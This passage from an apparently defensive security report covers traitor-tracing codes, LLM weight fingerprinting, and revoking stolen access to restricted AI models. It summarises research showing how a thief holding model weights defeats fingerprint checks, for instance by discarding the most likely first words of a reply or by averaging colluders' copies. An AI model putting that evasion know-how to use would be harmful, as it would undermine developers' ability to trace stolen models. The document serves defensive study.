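In Tardos's method, the developer draws a secret probability p for each place in the document, usually close to 0 or 1. Each recipient's copy gets a 1 in that place with probability p and a 0 otherwise. When a copy leaks, the developer scores every recipient at each place, and matching the leak on a rare symbol scores the most. If p is 0.1 and the leaked copy has a 1, a recipient who also has a 1 gains 3 points, while a recipient with a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient scores zero on average,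 since 0.1 × 3 = 0.9 × ⅓. Colluders' scores add up because they had to make the leaked copy from their own marks. The developer accuses anyone whose total passes a threshold.

This improved scoring also counts places where the leaked copy has a 0. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) proved that, with this scoring, a length of 23.79 c² ln(n/ε) is enough for any group of c colluders, where c is at least 2 and ε is the highest acceptable chance of accusing an innocent recipient. Tardos's original version needed 100 instead of 23.79. The table uses the 2011 formula with ε at 1%, except in the first row, where nobody colludes and a simple code is enough.

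| Colluders | Marks for 50 recipients | Marks for 200 recipients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | About 810 | About 940 |
| 3 | About 1,820 | About 2,120 |
| 5 | About 5,070 | About 5,890 |

Quadrupling the number of recipients makes the code only 16% longer, but protecting against five colluders instead of two makes it more than six times as long. Laarhoven and de Weger also showed that the constant in the formula for code length falls to about 4.93 for very large groups of colluders.

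Nobody can hide 940 harmless changes of wording in a ten-page report, so for documents a developer will usually have to settle for tracing a leaker who has only one copy. That is probably the most common case anyway, because few people who casually lend or leak a document would first arrange to compare copies with a rival company. But a hacker who breaks into two partners' systems gets two copies without anyone having conspired.

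### Fingerprints in model weights

A developer can hide a mark among the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights, and can often check for it without seeing the weights. To do this, the developer trains each copy to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If a suspicious model appears online, the developer asks it the question and sees whether it gives that answer.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, put 24,576 such question-and-answer pairs into a model with 8 billion parameters without much loss of ability. In another test, they inserted 8,192 pairs, and over 60% survived further training on ordinary instructions.

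Another simulation had three colluders among 2,048 recipients. Each of about 2,050 pairs had a roughly 24% chance of going into any given copy, so each copy had about 500. Colluders can ask their copies the same question and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree. But comparing copies cannot reveal the pairs that all three share, about 29 on average. An innocent recipient's copy would have only about 7 of those 29. The method identified at least one colluder almost every time.

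Their proof requires far more pairs for larger groups of colluders, nearly 800 times as many for five as for three. They think this hardly matters because running five copies side by side costs five times as much as running one. That argument is convincing if the colluders want to sell cheap access to a stolen model, but less so if they are spies who need only a few answers.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. It tested ten methods, including the one above, against a simulated thief who has the weights, knows how the fingerprinting works and offers the model to the public. The attacks stopped every secret question from identifying the model under eight of the methods, and stopped 94% and 65% of them under the other two. In one very simple attack, the thief's software discards the most likely first words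 of each reply, because a model trained on a secret answer gives that answer an unusually high probability. The thief's ordinary customers still got good answers.

A newer method, described in *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026), spreads the evidence more widely by encoding a 64-bit identity in 192 natural questions, each with two sensible answers. Hong and colleagues grouped the answers into 24 blocks and added error correction, so the developer can recover the identity even if 8 blocks are wrong or 16 are missing. The identity survived every test on three models, including further training, rounding the weights and merging with another model. But they did not test recipients who pool their copies, and 64 bits is far short of the 940 marks that Laarhoven and de Weger's formula requires for two colluders among 200 recipients.

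Colluders who have the model's weights can also average their copies into one. *BlackCATT* (2026) studied models trained jointly by several parties and found that ordinary marks did not reliably identify colluders after such averaging. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes a method for image generators that would make any merged copy useless.

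Giving each recipient a different mark is starting to take less computation. Most methods need a separate training run for each copy. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a generator that turns a written description of a fingerprint into the necessary changes to the weights in one step. They tested it on models of up to 7 billion parameters, which are far smaller than Mythos.

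For Glasswing, fingerprinting the weights would mainly help distinguish the cloud companies' copies, since partners hold no weights. Two marks with two possible values each would be enough to tell apart Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's copies. These marks can help after a public leak such as Mistral's, but if a government stole Mythos and ran it in secret, Anthropic could not query the model to check for them.

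### How quickly a developer can end access

The shutdown of June 2026 is the best public evidence of how fast a developer can cut users off. Anthropic received the order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Within hours, Claude's landing page listed one of the models as unavailable, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. By 12:25 am, Fortune (2026) had reported that Anthropic had disabled both.

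The often-quoted 90 minutes for the June shutdown is the deadline that an anonymous source described. Nobody has published when the last user lost access, but the reports suggest that Anthropic needed seven hours at most. The shutdown provides no evidence of how quickly Anthropic can find and cancel one stolen login among thousands, which is a different task from switching models off for everyone.

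Detecting an intruder usually takes much longer than cancelling their access. If a developer takes two weeks to notice an intruder and 90 minutes to remove them, halving the detection time would shorten the intruder's access by a week, while instant removal would shorten it by only 90 minutes.

A restricted programme has an advantage over a public service because lost access is harder to replace. The distillers replaced banned accounts easily, but an outsider who loses a partner's login has to find another willing or careless user, or get through an application that takes days or weeks.

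### Access left behind

Cancelling the stolen login may not remove the intruder. In the autumn of 2026, hackers obtained the digital identities that ConnectWise, a company that backs up other firms' cloud data, used in its backup software to enter customers' systems. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* reported that Microsoft blamed a group aligned with the Chinese state and counted attempts to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The count did not include how many of those attempts succeeded. In some customers' systems, Microsoft found new credentials and changed permissions.

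ConnectWise could switch off its own connections, but it couldn't see whether the hackers had created another way into a customer's system, so each customer had to check. The shutdown also left a gap in customers' records, because backups stopped until customers approved a strengthened version of the software.

The same thing could happen in an AI programme. An intruder with an administrator's login might add a user or create a new key before the developer cancels that login. The developer can find these additions if it reviews everything the account changed, but would have more trouble finding a small program on a contractor's server that passes outsiders' requests through somebody else's valid login. The intruder wouldn't need long to set this up. The FBI found that in some recent attacks using an automated hacking tool, intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access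 in under three hours.

Eurasia Review recommends that customers practise cutting off a supplier. In the drill, the customer disconnects the supplier, tries the old credentials and any new ones, and checks that none of them work before reconnecting the service. An AI developer could run the same drill with each vendor environment. This would interrupt testing for a few hours, but the developer would learn about a forgotten key before an intruder found it.

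### What stays with the intruder

Revoking all of an intruder's access can't recall the answers they have already saved or passed on. With good logs, though, the developer can find out which flaws the intruder learned about and ask the makers of the affected software to fix those first. If the logs show that the intruder used the model only to build simple websites, the response isn't urgent.

The developer has to preserve the logs as soon as it suspects a leak, because requests are otherwise deleted after 30 days. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it also needs the customer's help to read the logs, even though one of that customer's employees may have shared the login.
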